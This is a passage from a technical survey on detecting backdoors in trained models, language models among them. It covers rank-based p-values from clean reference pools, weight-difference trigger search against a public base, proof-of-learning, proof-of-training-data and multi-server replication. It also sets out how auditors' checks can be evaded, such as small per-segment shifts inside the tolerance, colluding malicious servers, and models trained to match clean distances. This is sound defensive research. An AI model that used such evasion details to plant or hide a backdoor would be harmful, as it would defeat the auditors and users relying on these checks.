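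Once the pool is large enough for the chosen level, more runs improve detection only moderately. Suppose the scores of honest models follow a normal distribution, and a backdoor raises the score by two standard deviations. At the 5% level, a test with a pool of 19 would detect this backdoor about 56% of the time, compared with about 64% for an unlimited pool. Using a distance on which the same backdoor raised the score by four standard deviations would improve detection much more than a thousand extra runs.

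The guarantee also holds only on average over all the pools that an auditor might have trained. Suppose the auditor flags any model that scores higher than all 19 reference scores. If these scores are independent, the chance that none of them falls in the top 10% of honest scores is $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%. About one auditor in seven would therefore have a pool with a true false-alarm rate above 10%. For a single audit, the 5% figure already includes this risk. But an authority that reused such a pool for many companies would have the same high false-alarm rate in every test. Bates and colleagues propose stricter p-values for such cases.

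Testing many models also produces more false alarms. If the authority tested 20 honest companies at the 5% level, it would get one false alarm on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, it could test each company at the 0.25% level, but this would take at least 399 clean runs. It could instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the models it flags. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard method for this, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works even when all the tests share one pool.

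### Smaller p-values from stronger assumptions

An auditor who can't do 99 training runs may instead fit a distribution to the scores. *TERD* (2024), a detector for image generators, includes a version that uses only clean models and sets each threshold at their mean plus three standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed with a known mean and standard deviation, 0.13% of clean models would exceed the threshold. If the auditor has to estimate both from 14 runs, the rate is about 0.6%. If the distribution isn't normal, the rate could be as high as 10%.

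A smooth curve fitted to a few honest runs can also miss the occasional outlier. If 4% of honest runs are outliers, as in *PolyPythias*, a pool of 14 has a 56% chance of containing none. Hennhöfer and colleagues smooth the reference scores, which allows p-values as small as the user likes, but they point out that this method no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate.

Setting a threshold for a very low false-alarm rate is difficult even with many models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) studies the related problem of determining whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The experiments used 256 retrained models for each benchmark and took the median of their thresholds, but the thresholds were still unstable at very low false-alarm rates.

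It therefore makes sense to report both the rank-based p-value and the distance in standard deviations. "Farther out than all 14 clean models, by six standard deviations" is more informative than a p-value of 0.067 alone, without implying more precision than 14 runs can give.

### When the recipe is uncertain

This method assumes that the reference runs follow the publisher's recipe. Suppose they do, and that a backdoor raises a model's score by 0.20 while training noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The backdoor then shifts the score by $0.20/0.05 = 4$ standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 5% of honest models catches 99% of the backdoored ones.

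Now suppose that unknown recipe details add variation of their own, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the two sources are independent, their variances add:

$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.158$$

The same backdoor is now a shift of only $0.20/0.158 \approx 1.3$ standard deviations, so at the same false-alarm rate, the test catches about 35% of backdoored models.

An auditor who overlooks uncertainty about the recipe will get false alarms. If every reference run uses the same guessed recipe, the scores vary by only 0.05, so the auditor sets the 5% threshold about 0.08 above their average. But the scores of honest models made with the publisher's actual recipe could be much farther from that average, and about 30% of them would exceed the threshold. Training more models with the guessed recipe doesn't help, because it improves the estimate of the 0.05 variation within a recipe but gives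 no information about the 0.15 variation between recipes.

Better disclosure helps. If the publisher's releasing the schedule and augmentation settings cut the recipe's contribution from 0.15 to 0.03, the total would fall to 0.058. The backdoor would again stand out, at 3.4 standard deviations, and the test would catch about 96% of backdoored models.

This example simplifies how real scores behave. A wrong recipe will usually increase the distance, but in the example it can raise or lower the score. False alarms could therefore be more common than 30%.

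The effect of a wrong guess also depends on which training setting is wrong and what the auditor measures. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate exceeded the threshold by only 5% and 6%, and rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) tested wrong guesses more systematically, though again for identifying training examples. An attacker trained 64 reference models while guessing the target's architecture, optimiser and augmentation. Guessing the augmentation correctly mattered most, while the choice of optimiser or a slightly different architecture made little difference. A backdoor auditor can't assume the same ranking, but could measure each setting's effect by changing one at a time in a few extra runs.

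With a short list of candidate recipes, the auditor can train a separate pool for each, calculate a p-value from each pool, and use the largest. Suppose there are five candidates and the publisher honestly used the third. The p-value from the third pool will be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time, so all five will be that low at most 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate therefore needs no further correction, as long as the true recipe is on the list. This takes 95 training runs instead of 19, and the test will miss a backdoored model that happens to resemble the clean models in any one pool.

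Mixing the candidate recipes in a single pool takes less compute. The auditor draws a recipe at random for each run, so the spread of the pool reflects both training noise and uncertainty about the recipe. But the p-value is valid only if the publisher's recipe is like another random draw from the list, which is hard to justify when one candidate is PyTorch's default and another is an obscure variant.

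### With only a final checkpoint

No published test appears to do this for a single final checkpoint with an unknown training recipe, although an exhaustive search might find one. Several methods examine a single finished model without reference runs, but they look for signs of a backdoor and don't test whether the declared data could have produced the model.

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a test that needs no data at all. If a trigger can send any image to one class, the final layer tends to build up unusually large weights for that class. The auditor adds up the weights for each class and calculates

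$$Q = \frac{\text{largest total} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest total} - \text{smallest}}$$

If nine classes have totals between 1.0 and 1.5 and the tenth has 3.0, then $Q$ is 0.75, which suggests that the tenth class is an outlier. In tests on more than 700 models, the method had a false-positive rate below 4%. But Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation in these weights depends on the architecture and dataset, and that a large collection of clean and backdoored models helps set the threshold. A semantic backdoor may not produce an outlier, because it doesn't send every image to the target class.

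*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's predicted labels to map the regions around clean images. In a backdoored model, the clean images' regions shrink and the target class takes up more of the surrounding space. The method doesn't require knowledge of how the publisher trained the model.

*No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest in which entrants had only each model's weights and 1% of its clean training data. An existing method reached about 60% accuracy, and the winning entry did substantially better. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 inspected complete checkpoints without any reference weights. It cleared 96 of the 103 clean checkpoints, but also 47 of the 114 that an attacker had edited.

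*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) scores a suspect language model by comparing it with a clean copy. The paper points out that these scores can't be calculated without that copy, and that a test based on the suspect alone would be a different method that needs its own validation. A test that uses a pool of models trained from guessed recipes also needs its own validation. An auditor can validate it by trying it on poisoned and clean models that a colleague has trained with recipes the auditor doesn't know.

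## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its public base

Developers often download a public base model, train it further on a smaller dataset, and publish the result. An auditor who has the same base can compare the two models directly. This is much easier than auditing a model trained from scratch, because the auditor knows the starting weights and the training run is short and takes little compute to repeat.

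### Why a known base helps

Models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same weights, so their hidden units still correspond. The auditor can subtract one model from another, weight by weight, without matching the units first.

Training noise also has less time to build up. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights. One of their runs used 2,400 examples for three epochs in batches of 32, or 225 steps and at most 3.7 million tokens. A thousand runs of this size would process less than 1% as much text as the training of Open-1B.

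If $W_0$ is the base and $W^*$ is the suspect model, the weight difference is

$$\Delta^* = W^* - W_0$$

The difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base's weights is usually small. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, by the independent researcher Snigdha Khilar, the norm of this difference for a clean fine-tune was about 0.1% of the norm of the base weights.

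The difference can also reveal part of the training recipe. If the publisher froze some of the weights, the difference for those weights is exactly zero. If the publisher used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, the difference has low rank. With LoRA of rank 8, for example, each matrix difference has at most eight singular values above rounding error.

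Honest fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a difference from the base is not suspicious in itself. Even a large change in one place may be normal, because fine-tunes of the same base tend to change it in similar ways. Khilar measured how strongly two unrelated clean fine-tunes had changed the processing of each vocabulary token, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore needs several clean fine-tunes of the same base to learn which changes are normal, and can then rank the suspect among them, as in a pool of full training runs.

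### Finding a trigger in the weights

Khilar used this idea to look for the trigger itself. The backdoored models answered questions about capital cities. Normally they gave the right answer even if the user suggested a wrong one, but after a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" they agreed with the user. Khilar also trained the models to answer honestly after similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", so a method that only detected unusual opening phrases could pick the wrong one.

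The method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base honestly six times. One of these models, $W_{\text{ref}}$, is the reference, and the other five show how much clean fine-tunes vary.

2. Run the base model on every token $k$ in the vocabulary and record $x_k$, the list of numbers that enters a given layer when the model reads that token. Khilar averaged this over five neutral sentence openings.

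3. Calculate how strongly the suspect's weights differ from the reference's in their effect on each token:

$$\sigma(k) = \|(W^* - W_{\text{ref}})\,x_k\|$$

Here $W^*$ and $W_{\text{ref}}$ are two versions of one matrix that takes the layer's input. The score for a group of such matrices is the average of their individual scores.

4. Calculate the same score for every pair among the five clean fine-tunes. For each token, find the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ over these ten pairs, and standardise the suspect's score:

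$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

5. Take each token's highest $z$ across the early layers, and report the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9.0 and "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0. Clean pairs average 8.8 for "the", with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its standardised score is 0.5. They average 1.0 for "ledger", with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its standardised score is 8, and it ranks above "the" despite its lower raw score.

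In a test on three backdoored models, the method found a trigger token in all three with standardisation and in none without it. It also worked on all six models tested when the clean fine-tunes had learned an unrelated task, which is useful if the publisher hasn't released the fine-tuning data.

In the main test, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The auditor can get a candidate without running the untrusted model.

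These results come from one artificial task and two models with fewer than half a billion weights each. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, and a real attacker might put it in far fewer. Trainers who knew how the method worked could defeat it without weakening their backdoors.

The method also finds a trace of the trigger without finding the mechanism behind the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the method examines to their base values, the attack success rate was still 97%. In another model, the method ranked the trigger first even though the backdoor had stopped working. The auditor therefore has to test the candidate trigger on the suspect model, in isolation, to see whether it does anything.

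### False alarms from a different learning rate

The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar took each model's highest standardised score and set the threshold at the largest of these among clean models not used in the standardisation. This threshold flagged every backdoored model, but it also flagged two of six other clean models, the false alarms mentioned earlier, which were both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

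This is direct evidence that a wrong guess about the recipe can make a clean model look backdoored. The changes that all fine-tunes share probably no longer cancelled out. Suppose the task moves a certain weight by 1 unit at the usual learning rate. Subtracting the reference from another fine-tune trained at that rate gives $1 - 1 = 0$. If the suspect was trained at a quarter of that rate and its weight moved by only 0.25, the subtraction gives $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$. The five clean fine-tunes never differ from the reference in this way, so the suspect's standardised score is high.

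Khilar's remedy was to rescale each model's change from the base before comparing it with the reference. If $\Delta$ is the change in one part of the model and $m$ is the median size of that change among the clean fine-tunes, the rescaled change is

$$\tilde{\Delta} = \frac{m}{\|\Delta\|}\,\Delta$$

In the example, this turns 0.25 back into 1, and the shared change cancels again. With rescaling, the test flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored one. Rescaling also corrected an error in the other direction, reducing the score of one model trained at twice the usual rate from 23 times the threshold to 11 times.

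Six clean models are too few to show that the problem is solved, since the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. Rescaling also corrects only the size of the change, but a different dataset or optimiser can alter its direction too.

The TrojAI programme had similar trouble with a much wider range of detectors. Reese and colleagues report that many of them worked well across different architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of epochs. An auditor of a fine-tuned model should therefore vary the learning rate and training length among the clean fine-tunes, which is practical when each run is short.

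### Subtracting the base before classifying

An auditor with enough labelled examples can train a classifier on weight differences. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this for TrojAI's contests in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They subtracted the common base model's weights from each model's, divided each block of weights by its standard deviation, and trained a linear classifier on up to 1,000 of the most informative weights.

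They compared the classifier's AUC with and without the subtraction:

| Round and task | Starting weights | Without subtraction | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | Public base | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | Public base | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 13, object detection | Public base | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 15, question answering | Public base | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 14, simulated control tasks | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
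| 16, simulated control tasks | Random | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Subtraction helped in three of the four rounds with a public base and made no difference in the two with random starting weights. In round 13, the test models had different triggers from the training models, and the classifier did little better than guessing with or without subtraction.

As Huster and colleagues point out, subtracting the same base weights from every model shifts them all equally, so it can't by itself make clean and backdoored models easier to separate with a linear formula. The scaling step may explain the improvement. If the subtraction comes first, dividing by the standard deviation puts the fine-tuning changes on a common scale, much as Khilar's rescaling does. Without the subtraction, the standard deviation depends almost entirely on the base weights, which are far larger than the changes.

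Sorting the weights by size greatly improved the classifier for models trained from random weights but made it worse for fine-tuned ones. In round 11, it lowered the AUC for ResNets from 1.0 to 0.80. The hidden units of fine-tuned models already correspond, so sorting only discards information about where each change occurred.

The classifier generally needed about 50 models labelled as clean or backdoored, whereas Khilar's method needs six clean ones. Huster and colleagues also found that the classifier worked less well on a larger language model than on two smaller ones doing the same question-answering task. They suggest that a model with spare capacity can learn a backdoor with less visible change to its weights.

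The TrojAI programme's final conclusions are similar. Reese and colleagues found that fine-tuning every model from one source made detection "significantly easier", because a detector could examine how each model had changed from that source. Where possible, they trained models from scratch to make the contests harder, but this would have cost too much for the large language models. They conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when a reference set is available, and is much less effective on large, complex ones.

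Khilar cites a 2026 study by Lelle that measured this decline. A detector for backdoored LoRA fine-tunes had an AUC of 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on one with 7 billion. TrojAI left models above 7 billion weights largely untested, and many of today's models are far larger.

### Reading what a fine-tune changed

More recent methods try to describe a fine-tune's effect in words. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several of them on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Some methods compare the weights of the base and fine-tuned models, while others compare their activations or outputs on ordinary text.

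The best weight-based method subtracts the base's matrices from the suspect's, using only the matrices that write each layer's output. It then finds the singular vectors of the difference with the largest singular values, which are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most, and estimates which words each direction would make the model more likely to produce. For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, "whale" ranked first in the combined list, and the rest of the top ten included "the", "for" and "who".

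This method ranked a word related to the backdoor in its top ten for 11 of 12 backdoored models. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor would have to spot them in the list without knowing them in advance. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, so its effect was probably unusually strong. The weight-based methods and the text-based methods failed on different models, and Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds.

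Clean controls show why comparing a suspect model with its base alone isn't enough. Each backdoor had a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and in its LoRA version the weight method ranked words associated with refusing near the top. The method ranked those words just as high for the control, which had only learned to refuse, so the ranking couldn't count as a successful detection.

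The same thing happened when they searched for triggers. Their method ranked the nonsense word "BadMagic" first in a backdoored model, but it also ranked high in the control. Both models had learned to recognise the word, but only the backdoored one had learned to misbehave when it appeared. An auditor who found such a word could conclude that it probably occurred in the fine-tuning data. If the declared data didn't contain it, the publisher would need to explain why, but the auditor would still have to test whether the word triggered anything.

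To compare behaviour in larger models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from six bases with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and tested them against clean fine-tunes. Accuracy on three general tests hardly differed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the backdoored models scored from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. An auditor would need several clean fine-tunes to know whether a shift of that size was unusual.

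Hughes and colleagues also examined the direction in each model's activations that is associated with refusing a request, but its strength differed too little between clean and backdoored models to be useful for detection. Finding the trigger by trying out tokens was also difficult, because many tokens besides the planted one made the backdoored models comply with harmful requests. The auditor could see that something was wrong but could not tell which token the attacker had chosen.

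### A backdoor already in the base

None of these comparisons can show that the base model is free of backdoors. If the backdoor is in $W_0$ and the fine-tuning was honest, $\Delta^*$ will look like the difference from any other honest fine-tuning run. The auditor's clean fine-tunes start from the same base, so they will probably inherit the backdoor too. Khilar gave 17 backdoored models an extra epoch of clean fine-tuning, after which the average attack success rate was still 99%. Comparing outputs wouldn't help either, even on inputs with the trigger, because the suspect and the clean fine-tunes would misbehave in the same way.

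Khilar assumes that the base is trustworthy, as do Petrowitsch and colleagues. An auditor could check that assumption by repeating the base model's training, but would need its training data and enough computing power for the whole run. Qwen's developers have released only partial information about their data, so nobody outside the company could do this for the model that Petrowitsch and colleagues used. The auditor should therefore identify the exact base file by its hash and limit any conclusion to what happened after that file was made.

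## Replaying short segments of training from saved checkpoints

If the publisher saved checkpoints throughout training, the auditor can replay short segments instead of the whole run and compare each result with the publisher's next checkpoint. Like two fine-tunes of one base model, the replay and the original run start each segment from the same weights and have little time to diverge.

### How fast replays drift

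Jia, Yaghini and colleagues measured this drift in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, then repeated the training with the same starting weights, batches and settings, so that only the arithmetic could differ. They divided the distance between the two runs by the distance between two unrelated models, which had different starting weights and data orders. A value of 1 means the repeat ended as far from the original as the unrelated models were from each other.

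| What they repeated | Euclidean distance between weights, relative to unrelated models |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, from the original weights | 0.001 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |

Deterministic operations lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and they didn't reduce the drift at all for a ResNet-50. Many developers already save checkpoints about once per epoch. With checkpoints saved that often, short replays of a ResNet-20's training stayed closer to the original than a deterministic repeat of the whole run did.

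The length matters so much because rounding differences compound. If each step adds a new difference of size $r$ and multiplies the existing one by $g$, two runs that start from the same weights are at most this far apart after $k$ steps:

$$r\,(1 + g + \dots + g^{k-1}) = r\,\frac{g^k - 1}{g - 1}$$

If $g$ is 1.07, the limit is about $14r$ after 10 steps and $12{,}000r$ after 100. Loading the publisher's next checkpoint resets the difference to zero, so the auditor can check a long run in segments without error building up from one to the next.

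The drift is only this small if the auditor uses the publisher's data order and random augmentation. Otherwise the two runs train on different examples from the first step. If the optimiser keeps a state, as Adam does, the checkpoint must include that state as well as the weights, as Shavit points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning mainly for ownership disputes. Someone who stole a finished model would have its weights but no record of how they developed. The method works as follows:

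1. During training, the trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps. The trainer also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.

2. The trainer encrypts and signs the record and publishes a time-stamped signature, which makes later changes detectable.

3. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, checks each layer's weights against the declared starting distribution. On average, a ResNet-20 failed this test after seven training steps and a ResNet-50 after one. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

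4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each epoch.

5. For each selected segment, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the $k$ steps with the recorded batches and settings, and gets $W'_{t+k}$. The segment passes if

$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a model distance and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

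Checking the largest weight changes is a good way to catch a thief who joins a short training run of their own to the stolen weights, because the join leaves one huge jump. In a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, a verifier who checked 200 random steps would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump.

A publisher who plants a backdoor leaves no such jump. Training on poisoned examples at a low learning rate can even change the weights less between checkpoints than honest training does, so the auditor should also replay some randomly chosen segments. Jia and colleagues also suggest random checks, because a forger could distract the verifier by making a few legitimate updates with a very high learning rate.

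Shavit and Choi et al. both report that later researchers forged proofs that passed the original checks. The original method also aimed only to make forgery require at least as much computation as honest training. That may deter a thief who wants to save on computing, but a publisher with a backdoor to hide may be willing to use more.

### What fits inside the tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than the training noise, or honest publishers would fail the check. It also has to be smaller than the distance between unrelated models. For one-step replays of the ResNet-20, any value from 0.001 to 1 meets both conditions. Jia and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to the average size of a few gradient updates.

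This is far too loose to catch a single poisoned example. If an attacker replaces one clean example $x$ in a batch of $B$ with a poisoned one, $x'$, plain gradient descent changes the resulting weights by

$$-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\nabla L(x') - \nabla L(x)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the loss. Suppose the batch has 128 examples and the difference in brackets is ten times as large as the batch's average gradient. The weights then move by $10/128$, or about 8%, of a normal update. A tolerance of three updates is almost 40 times as large.

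Small changes can also add up over many segments. Each replay starts from the publisher's own checkpoint, which already includes any earlier tampering. Suppose distances are scaled so that unrelated models are 1 apart, noise moves the weights by at most 0.01 per segment, and the tolerance is 0.03. A publisher could add a shift of 0.02 in every segment and always pass. Over 45 segments, shifts in the same direction could total 0.9 if training didn't undo any of them.

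The auditor can narrow this gap by measuring the noise for each model and shortening the segments, but still needs to allow some tolerance unless the replay is exact.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues consider a developer who really did train the model but lies about the data. To limit the ways of doing this, they derive the seed for the starting weights and data order from the dataset itself:

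$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1, \dots, d_a$ are the training examples, $\circ$ joins the hashes, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short random number that the developer chooses. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different data order. The developer therefore can't edit the dataset afterwards and keep the same order, or choose convenient starting weights.

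They then test whether each checkpoint really came from the declared examples. A language model temporarily fits the text it has just seen better than other text. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they define memorisation as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.2 at two neighbouring checkpoints, while the loss on one example falls from 3.2 to 3.0. Memorisation of that example has risen from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model learned from it during the segment between those checkpoints. If the declared examples in a segment show no such rise, the developer may have invented the checkpoint.

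Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Testing 1% of the data was enough to detect false checkpoints they had made by averaging real ones.

The test can also reveal whether some of the declared data was left out of training. Omitted examples should behave like held-out text, so about 10% of them should fall in the bottom tenth of the held-out range for rise in memorisation. If only 0.5% of a segment's declared examples fall that low, at most about $0.5/10 = 5\%$ of them can have been left out. This estimate distinguished complete segments from segments with 5% of the data removed, but it was much less precise for a Pythia model with 70 million weights.

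The memorisation test can't detect added data, because the auditor doesn't have the extra examples to test. Choi and colleagues confirmed this by secretly adding data to a single segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The test showed no difference in either case.

Replaying the segment revealed the added data, because the developer's checkpoint was farther from the replay than honest repeats were from one another. A replay also detected an addition of one thirty-second (about 3%) to a training segment of the 70-million-weight Pythia model.

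The auditor can choose which segments to replay by looking for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints. A developer could hide such a change by secretly replacing some of the declared text with an equal amount of other text. The auditor might then detect the omission with the memorisation test if enough declared text was left out.

These additions were large by the standards of backdoor attacks. Each GPT-2 segment covered about 490 million tokens, so 5% is about 25 million. A hundred poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would total 100,000 tokens, or 0.02% of the segment. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted through a small amount of added data or small direct changes to the weights.

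The method also makes several assumptions about access and training:

- The auditor has the full dataset, code, seeds and checkpoints, and hardware that can approximately reproduce a segment.
- The developer fixes the dataset in advance, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates data as it trains.
- The developer saves at least two checkpoints per epoch.
- The model memorises recent examples measurably. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. All the experiments used language models, and image models that see each example many times may need a different test.

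### Comparing several providers with RTTD

Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data both rely on records from the developer. In their later work on outsourced training, Jia and colleagues instead ask several cloud providers to train the same segment. Their method, RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect), works as follows:

1. The client hires a primary server to train the model and downloads a checkpoint after every segment.

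2. For some segments, the client sends the starting checkpoint, data and training instructions to all $n$ servers. Each server trains for $k$ steps and returns a model.

3. The client computes the distance between every pair of returned models, using Zest by default. With 16 servers, there are 120 pairs.

4. The client assumes that at least a share $r$ of the servers is honest. If half of the 16 are, then 28 of the distances are between honest models. The client sorts all 120 distances and finds the 28 neighbouring values with the smallest variance. This tightest cluster stands in for the honest distances.

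5. An honest primary server should have at least seven distances, one to each of the other honest servers, that look like those in the cluster. The client looks for such a group among the primary server's 15 distances and compares it with the cluster using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The primary server passes if the p-value is at least 0.01. (The last comparison in the printed pseudocode appears to be reversed.)

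The tightest cluster should be the honest one because honest servers all learn the same task, while each malicious server also learns its own backdoor. This reasoning fails if malicious servers cooperate, because identical backdoored models have a distance of zero from each other and can form the tightest cluster if there are enough of them.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

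$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{cluster}}(x) - F_{\text{primary}}(x)|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of distances that are at most $x$. If every distance in the primary server's group is larger than every distance in the cluster, $D$ is 1. The p-values are approximate because distances that involve the same model aren't independent.

### How well RTTD worked

The main experiments used two image networks, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-11 on German traffic signs. Eight servers trained honestly with different random seeds, and the other eight each planted a different backdoor. Three of the backdoors used visible patches, and the rest used subtler methods such as slightly warping the image or reducing its range of colours. Each segment lasted about five epochs and usually started halfway through training.

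The 239 correct classifications out of 240 mentioned earlier come from 15 such experiments. Every malicious server had a p-value below 0.001. The one misclassified server was honest and had a p-value of 0.002, so a significance level of 0.001 would have avoided the error, although Jia and colleagues only knew this afterwards.

Some of these segments started from a model that already had a backdoor, and RTTD correctly didn't flag the honest servers that continued its training. A clean replay of one segment therefore doesn't show whether earlier segments were trained honestly.

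RTTD needed about six honest servers to classify more than 95% of servers correctly. Six were enough whether they made up 75% of the servers or only 27%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test explains much of this requirement. With $h$ honest servers, it compares $h(h-1)/2$ cluster distances with $h-1$ distances from the primary server. If the two groups don't overlap at all, the standard exact p-value is

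$$p = \frac{2}{\binom{h(h-1)/2 + h - 1}{h-1}}$$

| Honest servers | Distances in the cluster | Distances from the primary server | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 0.0001 |

With three or four honest servers, even a blatant attack can't produce a p-value as low as 0.01. Jia and colleagues got a p-value of 0.2 for backdoored models when they used five servers, three of them honest. They could still identify the malicious servers by replacing the test with an outlier-detection rule, but they chose the rule's threshold to fit their own results.

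Segments of 400 to 4,000 steps gave similar results, but raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 spread the honest models so far apart that RTTD could no longer find their cluster reliably. Its accuracy was also only 74% at the very start of training, when the weights are random and the first few batches can send honest models in different directions.

Jia and colleagues consider these limitations minor because the client chooses the learning rate, high rates are most common early in training, and later training may erase an early backdoor. They confirmed the last point for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

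These arguments are weaker for a published model. The auditor has to use the publisher's learning rates, and PyTorch's older ResNet-50 recipe keeps its highest rate for a third of the run. Further training also does not always erase a backdoor. Khilar's backdoors in small language models survived an extra epoch of clean fine-tuning almost intact.

RTTD remained effective against attackers who knew how it worked. They trained a clean model, then trained the backdoored model to match its answers on Zest's masked images. This brought the models closer together, but the distances never overlapped with those for honest models. Knowing exactly which images the client would use barely helped the attackers.

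### Using replicated segments in an audit

An auditor with a publisher's checkpoints can use the same idea without hiring other providers. The auditor knows its own replays are honest, so it doesn't have to guess which cluster is honest. It can rank the publisher's next checkpoint among the replays, as with a pool of full training runs. Replaying a 2,000-step segment 19 times takes 38,000 steps, while 19 full reference runs of 90,000 steps each would take 1.71 million.

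The replays should vary in the same ways as the publisher's run might. If the auditor uses the recorded data order and one type of GPU in deterministic mode, all 19 replays may be identical. An honest publisher's checkpoint would then look like an outlier if it came from another type of GPU. Using several types of GPU would give a more realistic spread.

Testing several segments increases the risk of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the 5% level, an honest publisher has a 23% chance of failing at least one. Testing each segment at the 1% level keeps the total risk below 5%, but requires 99 replays per segment. Five segments would then take 990,000 steps, 11 times as many as the original run.

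### How many segments to check

Suppose training takes $T$ steps, and the auditor divides it into $T/k$ segments of $k$ steps each and replays $m$ of them at random. If the publisher tampered with only one step, that step is in one segment. The chance that the auditor replays that segment is

$$\frac{m}{T/k} = \frac{mk}{T}$$

In an example by Jia and colleagues, a run has 45 segments of 2,000 steps. If only one segment was tampered with, an auditor who replays five at random has a $5/45$, or 11%, chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to replay 43.

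The odds are better if the tampering affects more segments. If it affects $j$ of $N$ segments, the chance of replaying at least one is

$$1 - \binom{N-j}{m}\bigg/\binom{N}{m}$$

With 45 segments, this gives:

| Segments replayed | 1 tampered segment | 5 tampered segments | 10 tampered segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 46% | 73% |
| 10 | 22% | 73% | 94% |
| 20 | 44% | 96% | 99.9% |

These are upper limits, because they assume that replaying a tampered segment always reveals the tampering. If a replay reveals it only half the time, the 11% falls to under 6%.

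Replication can also use more compute than it saves. RTTD with 16 servers requires 15 extra copies of each checked segment. Checking five segments takes 150,000 extra steps, 1.7 times the original run, for an 11% chance of catching a one-step change. Replaying each segment once with a fixed tolerance takes only 10,000 steps, but the auditor then needs a reliable tolerance and the original data order.

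The publisher must hand over all the checkpoints before learning which segments the auditor will replay. It makes sense to include the last segment every time, since no later training can weaken a backdoor planted there. The auditor should choose the others at random, or a publisher could plant the backdoor in a segment the auditor never checks.

### Could a few poisoned examples slip through?

Choi and colleagues believe that they could, and the tolerance calculation supports them. Jia and colleagues have evidence that suggests otherwise. They argue that learning a backdoor changes a model's overall behaviour, even on ordinary inputs. When they varied the attack success rate of one sophisticated type of backdoor, the backdoored models remained clearly different from the clean ones, even when the attack worked no better than random guessing.

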